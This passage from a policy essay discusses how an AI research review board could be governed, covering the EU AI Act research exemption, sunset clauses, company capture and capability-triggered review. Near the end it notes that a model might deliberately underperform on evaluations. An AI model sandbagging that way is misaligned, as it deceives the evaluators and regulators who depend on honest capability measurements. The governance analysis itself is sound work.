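Restricted sharing is the most awkward case under these rules. The team in the example could publish its chatbot-attacking agent without a licence but might need one to give it to ten vetted testers abroad, so the law could make the less cautious choice easier. Wasil and colleagues noted that export exemptions can encourage companies to put information in the public domain.

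### The EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also leaves most research outside its scope. *Article 2* exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but this second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under *Recital 25*, the law should respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but kept both exemptions.

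The university's early work on the agent would therefore normally fall outside the Act, but a trial on a hospital's real chatbot might not. It is less clear whether the company's own use of the agent is exempt, because under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. The company could argue that it uses the agent solely for scientific research, but a regulator could reply that the agent is helping to build the next commercial product.

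Neither exemption forbids independent review. Under the EU AI Act, research is still expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, and European funders could add the board's questions to their own. But the Act does not let officials require the board's approval before a scientific project starts. Requiring approval would take a condition in a grant or contract, or another law.

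### Rules that harden and mandates that grow

Early rules may outlive their usefulness. A board that spent years reviewing attacks on chatbots might keep the same definitions after the main danger had shifted to agents that attack other computers. A sunset clause would help by making each category of covered research expire after three years unless outside reviewers renewed it. The reviewers would consider how many papers changed, how many appeals succeeded, and what misuse followed publication.

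Renewal can become routine, because a reviewer who drops a category may be blamed for a later attack, while nobody notices the papers that an unnecessary rule delays. A fixed expiry date can also remove a rule just as it starts to work, and frequent changes to US biosecurity policy have already prevented learning. Reviewers should be able to renew a category for one year while they collect more evidence, but only once.

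The staged design also risks mandate creep, the gradual extension of a body's powers beyond its original purpose. When the cryptographers considered voluntary review, George Davida feared that it would lead to compulsory review. Here that progression is intended, so the board should say so from the start and ask participants for fresh consent at every stage. Agreeing to receive advice would then not commit a researcher to following the board's orders.

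A limit on the number of required reviews would also restrain the board. With a limit of 400 a year, it would have to narrow one category before it could add another, which would give it a reason to drop trivial cases. But an important new kind of attack could appear when the board had no reviews left, and its members would then have a good argument for raising the limit permanently.

Appeals protect individual authors from a board that stretches its rules. Wasil and colleagues proposed an appeal for researchers who believe that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, but suggested that the review board itself could decide it. A separate panel would be fairer. Even so, authors may be unable to answer confidential evidence that they can't see, and a delay of months may hurt a small laboratory more than a large company. The panel should have its own deadline, after which the authors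 may publish.

### Control by the leading companies

A large developer might use the board to slow its competitors. It could also weaken the board from within. Wasil and colleagues worried that laboratories might dismiss their boards or that the boards might be "watered down". They proposed that managers visibly support the board and discuss disagreements openly, but this relies on managers whom the board may have to oppose.

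The design bars company employees from voting once the board controls access to restricted material, and gives publicly appointed members a majority once the board can refuse projects. Companies could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, but should not choose which cases the money supports. The board would publish each decision with its reasons, withholding only dangerous details.

These rules would not remove the companies' influence. Many of the people who understand the most advanced training methods work for the leading developers, own their shares or hope to work for them, so a strict ban on financial ties could leave the board without enough expertise. A loose ban would achieve little. Company specialists could give evidence on the record, and the voting members could pay independent specialists to challenge it.

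Published decisions would help outsiders notice favouritism only if there were enough decisions to compare. With hundreds of required reviews, outsiders could see whether small laboratories faced more delays. Project review might produce ten decisions a year, about very different projects, so even a serious bias could stay hidden for a long time. An outside auditor should therefore examine the full record of every refusal and a random sample of approvals.

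### When AI develops faster than the board

Project review could start too late whether each of the first three stages took one year or two. A board that opened in January 2027 would start project review in January 2030 with one-year stages and in January 2033 with two-year stages.

This is why measured capability can trigger project review, whatever stage the board has reached. Every few months, independent evaluators would run the research tasks on the best models, both those on sale and those still inside the laboratories. If agents completed half of the tasks, project review would begin within 30 days.

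The trigger will be unreliable if the test is flawed. A laboratory could withhold its strongest model, or a model might deliberately perform badly. The tasks might also be a poor measure of original research, even if they measure ordinary programming well. Evaluators need direct access to the company's models and records, and they should be able to recommend starting project review when other evidence suggests that the test has missed something. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been a good reason for such a recommendation, and it strengthens the case for starting project review immediately, alongside voluntary advice.

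A board that starts this way will have little experience. It could prepare by reviewing old projects without seeing the results and by keeping a list of specialists who can join at short notice. It would still lack the authority that comes from years of good decisions, so companies would be more likely to challenge its first refusal.

Emergency powers also make mandate creep easier. A power introduced early should lapse after 90 days unless an outside body, such as a legislature or a court, confirms it. That body would have to decide quickly, probably with evidence from the same evaluators and companies, and might approve almost anything after a frightening incident. If it refused, the laboratory could begin the project without the board's approval.
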